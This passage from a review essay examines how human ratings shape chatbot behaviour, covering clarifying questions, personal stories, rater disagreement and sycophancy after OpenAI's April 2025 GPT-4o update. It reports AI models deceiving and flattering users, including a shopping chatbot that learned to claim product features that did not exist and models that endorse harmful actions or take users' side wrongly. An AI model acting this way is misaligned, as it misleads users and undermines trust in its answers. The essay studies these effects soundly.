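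Users didn't welcome every question, though. One complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". People finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the ordinary model and 15.6% faster than with the instructed one, so they were about 6% slower with the instructed model than with the ordinary one. CollabLLM also made better suggestions, so its questions may explain only part of its higher ratings.

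*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a person's rating of the same conversation changes with time, which the previous study doesn't show. Its 200 participants shopped for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the features only from a chatbot. They rated the conversation from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

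| Chatbot | First rating | Second rating | Share of buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings from before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Trained on ratings from after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first chatbot had learned to claim features that products lacked, and people couldn't tell that the claims were false until later. Neither chatbot was trained to ask questions, so the study supports collecting ratings later but doesn't show that doing so would improve chatbots' questions.

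Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested questions more directly. Their 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a chatbot's help. Half of them answered two questions before each recommendation. The recommendations consisted of paragraphs that language models had generated in advance. Two of the three recommendations each person received contained one deliberate mistake. For example, a lock that had to be working within a week would take two weeks to arrive.

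People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than the other group. They also spent less time reading the recommendation (55 seconds vs. 81) and accepted it unchanged more often (60% vs. 46%). When the recommendation contained a mistake, they still accepted it 52% of the time, compared with 39% in the other group.

Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable. Their recommendations followed the preferences they had just stated, while the other group's followed preferences picked at random. The better evidence of misplaced confidence comes from within the group that answered questions. Participants pointed out 37% of the mistakes in parts of the decision that no question had covered, but only 23% of those in parts that a question had covered. Someone who has just said that they want to install the lock themselves may assume that the chatbot has taken care of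 the installation. (The covered parts also suited people's stated preferences better, which may have given them less reason to look closely.)

Raters can therefore overvalue a question when they score it at the end, and undervalue it when they score it at the start. They need to see what the question led to and know whether the final answer was right.

### How preference training affects questions

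If single-turn raters give lower scores to replies that ask questions, chatbots trained on their preferences should ask fewer of them. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for this effect by measuring how often language models check or show understanding in three ways: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They had the models write the expert's next message at each point in human conversations involving teaching, persuasion or emotional support. In emotional support, GPT-3.5 asked a follow-up question in 11% of messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters. It never asked for clarification, which the supporters did in 3% of messages.

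To isolate the effect of preference training, the researchers tested a small open model, Mistral 7B, at ten stages of the training. The longer the training lasted, the less the model's replies matched people's in when they clarified, followed up or acknowledged. One possible cause is that questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies in the training data, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. However, the dataset, UltraFeedback, contains an AI's preferences rather than people's.

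The study also examined models trained on human preferences from OpenAssistant, Reddit and Anthropic. The three behaviours became 7% to 12% less common on average, depending on the training method, and agreement with people about when to use them fell by about 40%. Instructions to raters may explain part of the decline, since Anthropic's guidance included criticism of a reply that asked questions before giving advice.

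With preference training, Mistral's follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages, but its clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9% and its acknowledgements from 12% to 19%. Mistral used them at the wrong moments. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions also did little to improve its timing. It then asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages, far more than the human supporters did, and its timing matched theirs only slightly better than before.

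Raters' individual choices are hard to interpret. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reproduces a pair of replies to a request for interesting beef patty flavourings. The rejected reply includes a question about whether the user wants something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The chosen reply recommends mayonnaise and mustard, and describes mayonnaise as "used as a weapon". The rater may have disliked being asked a question, or may have found the weapon remark funny.

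In real conversations with chatbots, users do much of the checking for misunderstandings. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages, and the chatbots did so in 2% of theirs. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% in a dataset where a person played the assistant. The tasks differed between the datasets, so the chatbots' failure to ask may not fully explain why users corrected them more often.

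These corrections matter for the Mother's Day example, where answering directly was better only if users could easily correct the answer. In WildChat, the probability that a user's message corrected or rephrased something rose from 12% to 30% when the user's previous message had done so. Either one correction often isn't enough, or difficult requests need several whatever the chatbot does. The chatbots in these logs are now old, and according to Zheng and colleagues, current assistants increasingly ask before they answer.

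### Three objections to a machine's personal story

A rater could dislike a chatbot's story because it is false, is irrelevant to the request, or takes up space in a short reply. "When my cat died, I sat the exam anyway and regretted it" is short and relevant to the student whose dog died, but it is false because the chatbot never had a cat. A story about a grandmother's kitchen in reply to a request for a pancake recipe could have all three faults.

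The best evidence about false statements by chatbots comes from *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022). Participants rated 880 short exchanges, each with one message from a person and one reply from a machine. They judged whether the machine could truthfully give that reply and, separately, whether they were comfortable with it doing so. The replies came from nine sources, including PersonaChat, a dataset in which crowdworkers chat as invented characters.

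The PersonaChat lines come close to testing the effect of falsehood alone, because they were short and at least loosely relevant. Each was a single sentence describing a character, and it followed an invitation such as "How about you?" or "tell me something new". Participants judged about half of these lines impossible for a machine to say truthfully, and were uncomfortable with about 30%. So they found at least 20% or so of the lines impossible but didn't mind them, which suggests that falsehood bothers people only some of the time.

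Participants' explanations also suggest that falsehood matters to them. The researchers read 215 explanations from people who had given at least one low or middling rating. In 25, people wrote that machines can't have feelings or preferences, and in 10, they wrote that the reply was bad or made no sense. But 80 were too unclear to classify, and the survey was about what machines can truthfully say, which was bound to make people think about truth. Comfort also isn't an overall score, since a person could be comfortable with a chatbot mentioning an invented cat and still rate the reply 40 out of 100.

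In the study by Saltz and colleagues, personal stories made the comments more informative under a restaurant guide but not under a political article. This is indirect evidence on relevance, because people wrote those stories, and a chatbot's personal story would be false even if it were relevant.

The third objection, that a story takes space from other text under a word limit, is probably too weak to explain much of PRISM's result. A 100-character story displaces about 100 characters of other text, and Kirk and colleagues found that an extra 100 characters added 2.7 points to a rating on average. Kyrychenko and colleagues estimate that raising a reply's personal-story score from 0 to 0.5 would lower a rating of 60 to about 43. Lost space could explain a drop that large only if the story replaced the most useful part of the reply.

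An experiment could separate the three objections by changing one thing at a time. In one version, the chatbot could tell the student about its own cat. In another, it could attribute the same story to a real student who had described it in an interview. The two versions would be equally long and relevant, so a difference in scores would come from the chatbot's claim to have had the experience. Other versions could use an unrelated story, or add the story to a full reply without cutting any advice.

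### Companionship and role-play

Whether a chatbot's personal story is true should matter least when the user has asked for fiction. Gros and colleagues mention an earlier chatbot that played Mount Everest. It would deceive nobody by complaining about climbers, and a user might reasonably rate it lower for refusing to talk about its past. But the study's participants rated isolated exchanges and weren't role-playing with a chatbot, so the results don't establish how much people enjoy such stories in role-play.

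Companion chatbots are a harder case, because some users may want the chatbot's feelings to be real. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot presented as a stranger who would forget the user with one presented as a lasting companion. Over two sessions, the chatbots asked people for facts or for feelings. People were more at ease sharing feelings with the companion when it had asked for facts first. Believing that the chatbot had emotions helped in some ways and hurt in others. The experiment was about what users disclosed, so it gives no direct evidence that they would like a companion with an invented life story.

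A chatbot may not need to tell personal stories to comfort people. In Gros and colleagues' study, participants saw lines from people playing an empathetic listener and judged that a machine could truthfully say about 90% of them.

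## How raters differ, and what averaging their scores does

The PRISM coefficients for curiosity, personal stories and the other qualities describe an average participant. A coefficient near zero could mean that nobody cares about a quality, or that some people like it and others dislike it. To look for such differences, Kyrychenko and colleagues split the participants by age (under or over 45), by whether they were male, by whether they were white, and by whether they gave more or less than 50 out of 100 to the statement that an AI language model should reflect their values or cultural perspectives.

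They put all four splits into one regression on the logarithm of the score. Each quality's coefficient is β + δ for members of a group and β for everyone else. Five of the 28 differences (δ) passed the paper's threshold.

| Group | Quality of the reply | Difference from everyone else (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | Toxicity | −0.864 (0.268) |
| Under 45 | Personal story | −0.318 (0.096) |
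| White | Reasoning and nuance | +0.305 (0.079) |
| Want AI to reflect their values | Reasoning and nuance | −0.294 (0.073) |
| Want AI to reflect their values | Curiosity | +0.220 (0.077) |

The paper's text covers all of these except the result for white participants, which appears only in a table. No difference between men and others passed.

All of these groups probably like reasoning and nuance, because the overall coefficient is 1.217 and a difference of 0.3 makes the preference only about a quarter stronger or weaker. The difference for curiosity matters more, because curiosity's overall coefficient is only −0.159. If the two groups were equally large, the coefficient would be about −0.05 among people who want AI to reflect their values and −0.27 among the rest. The age difference for toxicity is also large. If three-quarters of the participants were under 45, the coefficient for that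 younger group would be about −0.88, and older people would hardly mind toxicity.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of these results. At the paper's threshold, 28 tests should produce about half a false positive on average. After a strict correction for 28 tests, the first four differences would remain significant, but the one for curiosity would not.

A more serious problem is that some participants spread their scores more widely across the slider than others. The regression doesn't allow for this, though it does allow for participants who score everything high. If white participants' scores spread 25% more widely on the log scale than other people's, all their coefficients would be 25% further from zero, even if their tastes were the same. Reasoning and nuance would differ by +0.30, personal stories by −0.16 and curiosity by −0.04. The published estimates of +0.305, −0.143 and −0.086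 fit these predictions well. The estimate for toxicity (−0.625, just short of the threshold) is further from the predicted −0.16, but its standard error is 0.27.

Differences in how people use the slider explain the other groups' scores less well. People who want AI to reflect their values don't seem to mind personal stories less, as they would if they only used less of the slider. Younger people react much more strongly to toxicity but not to reasoning, so slider habits can't be the main reason for that difference either. A researcher could check by rescaling every participant's scores to the same spread or by comparing the groups' top picks, but Kyrychenko and colleagues did neither.

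The groups are also very broad. "Non-white" covers people in many countries, so a difference between white and non-white participants could come from nationality or from how comfortable people are reading English. The paper describes preferences for compassion, respect and affinity as fairly consistent across groups, but it could easily have missed a difference. For example, people under 45 seemed to value compassion more. The difference (+0.136) was nearly as large as compassion's effect in the full sample (0.176), but it fell short of the threshold.

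### Ratings of emotional awareness in the United States and Germany

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and then trained models on them. Each participant read five replies to messages about gender and rated each on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, emotional awareness, and "sensitivity and openness". Emotional awareness, which means recognising the user's emotions and taking them into account, is the closest of these to compassion. An uncensored model wrote the replies, sometimes under instructions to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

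About three people rated each reply, and in 85% of cases they didn't all give the same rating. Of the replies rated as emotionally aware, 21% were also rated as toxic.

| Group | Compared with | Scale | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity and openness | 1.28 |
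| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity and openness | 1.58 |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any scale. The paper reports the first ratio as men rating replies "18% less toxic", but it is an odds ratio. If 50% of women agree that a reply is toxic, about 45% of comparable men will agree. The regressions include 70 group comparisons, of which three or four would be significant by chance. The evidence is weakest for the differences between conservatives and liberals (p = 0.01 and 0.006).

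The researchers next fine-tuned seven open models on the ratings. They mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better- and worse-rated replies without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the new replies for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and marked each as emotionally aware or not.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's (by 0.035).

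The groups who saw more emotional awareness in the replies produced models that scored lower on it, perhaps because generous raters separate good replies from bad ones less sharply, which gives the model less to learn from. The result also depends on GPT-4o-mini's standard. If that standard is closer to white liberals' idea of emotional awareness, models trained on their ratings will score higher even if other groups would disagree. Two experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with about 85%, but the groups never rated the trained models.

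Ali and colleagues also trained models on the same toxicity ratings prepared in different ways.

| Preparation of the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating kept, merged into three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating kept except "neutral", merged into two points | −0.198 |
| Mean rating for each reply, rounded | −0.229 |
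| Majority vote, ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The shorter scales reuse the five-point answers, so these results measure what is lost by discarding detail. People who had only two options from the start might have answered differently.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety, and that majority voting suppresses it. But averaging also reduces each reply to a single rating, and it achieved 95% of the best result. Majority voting may have done badly because three people choosing among five options often all choose differently, and the "majority" is then one of their ratings picked at random. That would explain why it barely beat using one person's rating. Requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the replies to train on, which could explain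 its poor result too. Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model represents the minority's views any better.

In a last experiment, uncensored models trained to reduce toxicity and raise emotional awareness together improved much more with DPO than with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Toxicity fell by 0.159 with DPO and by 0.020 with GRPO. Training only to reduce toxicity lowered it further, by 0.243, and still raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional awareness itself (0.083).

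### A hundred opinions on one conversation

Three raters are too few to show how a population divides over a reply. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes ratings from far more people, who judged conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For each of 990 conversations, 60 to 70 people in the United States and India judged the chatbot's last reply. For another 350, the same 104 Americans judged the last reply in every conversation. Raters answered up to 24 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and anyone who answered "yes" to even one was counted as judging the reply unsafe. The ratings concern safety rather than compassion or respect, but few other datasets show disagreement in such detail.

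*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from these data. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters.

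Most annotation projects have only three to five raters per text, so the label for this reply would depend heavily on who rated it. A majority of three raters drawn at random from these 104 would call the reply unsafe about 63% of the time. The figure is 30% if all three raters are white and 78% if all three are Black.

To look for such patterns across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to the judgements of 252 raters. In simplified form, the rating that person i gives to conversation j is

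$$y_{ij} = a + r_i + c_j + \beta\, g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

r is how strict the person is in general, c is how unsafe the conversation seems to people in general, and g marks membership in a demographic group. Without r, the regression would count 350 ratings from one strict person as 350 separate pieces of evidence that their group is strict.

Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem. East Asian women were less likely to, and their odds of giving an "unsafe" rating were an estimated 53.5% lower than white men's. Comparing only women with men, or Asian raters with white raters, would not have shown these differences.

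These findings come from many ratings by few people. The sample had only 24 Asian raters of both sexes outside the South Asian group, so a handful of unusually relaxed women could produce the result. The regression also has no term for country, so the apparent effect of being South Asian may partly be a difference between India and the United States. Adding the combinations improved the model's predictions only slightly. The paper is inconsistent about age, since the text reports fewer "safe" ratings from older people while a figure caption reports fewer "unsafe" ones.

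### Predicting one person's rating

A real difference between groups can be of little use for predicting what one person will say. In the earlier example, 50% of women and 45% of men call a reply toxic. With equal numbers of each, always guessing "not toxic" is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the rater's gender doesn't improve on this, because guessing "toxic" would do no better for women and worse for men.

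Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much different facts about a rater do help. They trained a language model to predict people's ratings with no information about the rater, with demographic details, with examples of the person's past ratings, or with a "value profile". A profile is a short description of the person's values that another language model writes after reading the past ratings. The researchers defined the usefulness of a piece of information as the improvement in the log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating:

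$$I = \text{average of } \log\frac{p(\text{rating} \mid \text{text, information about the rater})}{p(\text{rating} \mid \text{text})}$$

If the model gives the actual rating a probability of 0.5 without the information and 0.6 with it, the gain is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18.

Past ratings helped most, and value profiles kept over 70% of that benefit in each of the four large datasets. Demographic details usually added little, even with all of a person's details combined, except in a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology predicted answers well.

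Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters in DICES, one of the four, into just two clusters by profile. The clusters kept 60% of the usable information and predicted ratings better than the rater's country did. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other described sensitivity to negativity and potential harm. When the researchers used four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. This is compatible with the findings of Homan and colleagues, since groups can differ on average while most of the variation lies within them. Ali and colleagues' data also show variation within groups, as people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning agreed only moderately about toxicity, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44.

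The word "values" may be too strong, though. A profile written from past ratings also captures how strictly a person uses the scale, and the two DICES clusters could simply be lenient and strict raters. Demographic details don't include this information, so the comparison favours profiles. This matters to someone who wants to claim that a chatbot respects its users' values, though not to a developer who only wants to predict ratings.

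The PRISM results are noisier, because that analysis had only about 8,000 choices from 1,400 people, but some of the profile clusters contrasted people who like simplicity with people who like nuanced, comprehensive answers. If that division is real, averaging hides some people who would rather have a short answer, even though the average preference for reasoning and nuance is strong.

### When opposite tastes cancel out

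Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to plan a weekend in Lisbon. A plain reply gives them a plan, and everyone scores it 60. A curious reply starts with a question about what they enjoy. Twenty-five people like the question and score the reply 90, while the other 75 find the question tiresome and score the reply 50.

The curious reply's average is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50, or 60, the same as the plain one's. A regression on these scores would find no effect of curiosity, because the overall effect is the average of the two groups' effects, weighted by size:

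$$0.25 \times (+30) + 0.75 \times (-10) = 0$$

All 100 people care about the question, but a researcher who saw only this result might conclude that none of them do. The division is visible in the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0 for the plain reply and about 17 for the curious one.

A developer who has these scores can combine them in several ways, and the chatbot's manner depends on which.

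Under majority vote, the plain reply wins by 75 to 25. Voting is simple, and no single rater can distort it by giving extreme scores. But it ignores how much people care. The 25 people who lose would each have gained 30 points, while the 75 who win each avoid a loss of only 10. A majority can also outvote the people who notice a problem. In DICES, the majority's verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the 350 conversations. Only the expert called the reply unsafe in 30% of the 350, and only the crowd did in 4%. The majority wasn't necessarily wrong, since the experts also write the safety-rating guidelines and may apply a stricter standard than the public would.

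The mean takes strength of feeling into account, so it makes the two replies equal. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment, it also worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. But it gives more weight to people who use the whole slider. A person who gives two replies 10 and 90 can cancel out eight people who lean the other way by 10 points each, even if all nine feel equally strongly. Rescaling every person's scores to the same spread removes this advantage, but it also exaggerates the differences between scores from people who really are indifferent.

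Separate models could give each group the reply it prefers. If the developer always knew who liked questions, the average score in the Lisbon example would rise from 60 to 67.5. If the developer guesses each person's preference correctly with probability q, the average is

$$52.5 + 15q$$

Guessing at random (q = 0.5) gives 60, no better than giving everybody the same reply. A guess that is right 80% of the time gives 64.5. If age or ethnicity raised q only to 0.55, the gain would be less than one point, and to get it the developer would have to treat people as typical members of a group. Each model would also have fewer ratings to learn from.

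Grouping people by their past ratings or value profiles should give better guesses about how they will score replies. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people could read and correct their own profiles, which most systems that model their users don't allow. But a profile is a guess about someone's values, and people may not want a company to make one. Personalized models can also reinforce habits that a developer would rather discourage, such as tolerance of toxic replies.

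The last option is to keep the distribution, which means training a model to predict that about a quarter of people will score the curious reply 90 and the rest will score it 50. The developer then knows that the reply divides people, and might look for one that suits both groups, such as a plan that ends with an optional question. But a distribution doesn't determine what the chatbot should say, so the developer still needs a rule for choosing. Estimating the distribution also requires many raters for the same reply, because three random raters would include nobody who likes the question 42% of the time, and ten would include nobody who likes it about 6% of the time. The distribution alone also doesn't identify who disagrees or why.

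Some disagreement also comes from carelessness, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating it from sincere differences needs more work. In PRISM, carelessness probably accounts for less of the disagreement than sincere differences do, since people agreed with their own earlier scores far more closely than with other people's.

Whatever rule a developer uses for training, a dataset should include every individual rating with an anonymous code for the rater. Anyone can then calculate a mean or a majority, but they couldn't tell from an average of 60 alone that 25 people liked the question.

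## Feedback from deployed chatbots and the effects of training on it

People in rating studies know that they are taking part in research. Companies also train chatbots on feedback from ordinary users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered its users. The evidence is better for some steps than for others in the argument that people reward warmth and that a chatbot trained on their ratings will therefore learn to flatter.

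### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

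The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, describes such clicks as one of the signals the company normally uses in training, so they weren't new. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

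An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

$$\text{honest} = 1 - 0.6w \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The flattering reply overtakes the honest one when w exceeds about 0.44. Below that weight the thumbs signal does little visible harm, which may help explain why each change looked beneficial by itself. (OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

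OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so if users were rewarding flattery, the test would have counted it as an improvement. OpenAI released the update because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive.

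OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison with the same update trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. We therefore know that a model trained partly on these ratings became sycophantic, but not how much the ratings contributed.

### Length and cheerfulness in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's public votes give a clearer view of what users reward. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind the website, adds style to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

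$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)\right)}$$

Here s is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two replies, and γ is the effect of that difference. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the two replies' combined length, then rescaled. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520.

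Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one unit longer than an equally strong model's wins 56% of the time. The same difference in lists gives a win rate of less than 51%. Adjusting for all four features changed the August 2024 ranking considerably.

| Model | Rank by votes | Rank after adjustment |
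|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The adjustment can remove real quality along with style. As LMSYS points out, a reply that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more accurate.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also examined emojis and tone. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages. Positive replies beat neutral ones 59% of the time, and very positive replies did so 64% of the time. These win rates aren't adjusted for the model or the length of the reply.

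The regression does adjust for both, and it gives tone much smaller coefficients than length (0.238).

| Tone | Coefficient | Coefficient without length and formatting in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Adjusting for length and formatting thus removes between a third and nearly half of the apparent benefit of a positive tone. Emojis made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that very negative replies did fairly well because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Mildly negative replies lost to neutral ones 64% of the time, so their conclusion that people prefer either positive or negative emotion to a dry reply goes too far.

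After the adjustment for style and tone, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the Arena team that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The model's fall suggests that some of the customising affected style and tone, though the statement doesn't describe what Meta changed.

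Here, "very positive" meant enthusiastic and excited, which is different from compassionate. Findeis and colleagues found that empathy gave a reply only a slight advantage in Arena. The votes therefore show a modest preference for cheerfulness, though a cheerful reply can still contradict the user.

### Replies that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested directly whether people reward agreement. In two experiments with about 800 people each, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

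The table shows how much taking the user's side changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, stated author also varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
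| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a reply that took their side. These are intentions and practice messages, so they don't show whether anyone would apologise less in real life.

The first experiment separated agreement from warmth by including replies that endorsed the user in a neutral, machine-like style and replies that criticised the user in a warm, human-like one. Participants rewarded agreement, but the warm style had no clear effect on their ratings of quality, how right they felt or their willingness to make amends. It weakened the effect of agreement on moral trust, though, which is the belief that the adviser has integrity.

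The difference in quality is also fairly small. In the experiment on real conflicts, the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59% of the time. Part of that advantage could come from a dislike of criticism, which Cheng and colleagues could not measure separately because they had no neutral condition. They left one out because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

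Models already take the user's side often. Across 11 models, an average of 51% of replies said users weren't at fault in disputes where Reddit had decided they were. In response to statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature, 47% of the replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action endorsed it. But only about 22% of a typical model's replies did either, so clear endorsements were closer to 10% of all replies.

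### Agreement in preference data

If raters favour agreement this way in everyday use, existing preference data should show it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* uses a language model to grade how much replies in three datasets agree with a claim the user makes. The model's grades matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
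|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Replies agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Win rate of the more agreeable reply, without ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong, in points | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of this weak preference is harmless because the user was right. But the preference is strong among Arena's voters in the last row, which covers the situation that Cheng and colleagues studied. That result may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, which would give it a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Arena's gap was also larger when a mistake could do serious harm (16.3 points) than when it would matter little (7.8 points).

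In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred replies that didn't endorse a wrong claim of this kind. Raters' taste for flattery therefore varies, and it seems to depend on who they are, what they are asked to judge and which replies they see.

### From a slight preference to a habit

A chatbot trained on a slight preference can end up with a strong habit. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a setting β controls how strong the penalty is. If training runs to its theoretical end, the odds of a flattering reply become

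$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}\right)$$

where p₀ is the original share of flattering replies and Δr is the difference in reward between a flattering reply and an honest one. A 59% win rate corresponds to a Δr of about 0.36. Suppose the model starts by flattering half the time. With β = 1, it ends up flattering 59% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it ends up flattering 97% of the time.

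This calculation assumes that the reward model learns a preference for agreement whether or not the user is right. A good reward model could instead learn that people like agreement when they are right, and the chatbot would then agree more only in those cases. Other rewards, such as one for accuracy, can also offset the preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* doesn't show which of these happens in practice, because it doesn't train a model on the human choices it examines.

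Two earlier studies give more direct support for the idea that training on ratings can lead a model to tell pleasing falsehoods, though neither shows that a preference for warmth was responsible. As the same paper recounts, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was optimised more strongly against a preference model. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given before buyers knew the outcome, and it learned to claim features that products lacked.

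In this paper, the researchers trained models on an AI judge's scores. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. Some of the instructions plainly rewarded agreement. For example, those for supportiveness gave credit to replies that "validate [the user's] views" and marked down those that challenged the user. For each value, the researchers trained one small Llama model using these instructions and another using instructions that favoured the opposite quality.

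After 1,000 training steps, the models trained toward the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained toward their opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after 10 steps and was still widening. A model trained with neutral instructions wrongly agreed in 37.9% of cases, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. Of 20 randomly chosen values, some increased flattery and others reduced it.

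Flattery can also increase without further training. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, and the paper tests a similar effect in 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message increased wrong agreement by 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The invented users stated their preferences more plainly than real users do, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Even so, the ratings a deployed chatbot was trained on may not fully explain its flattery.

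### Models trained to sound warmer

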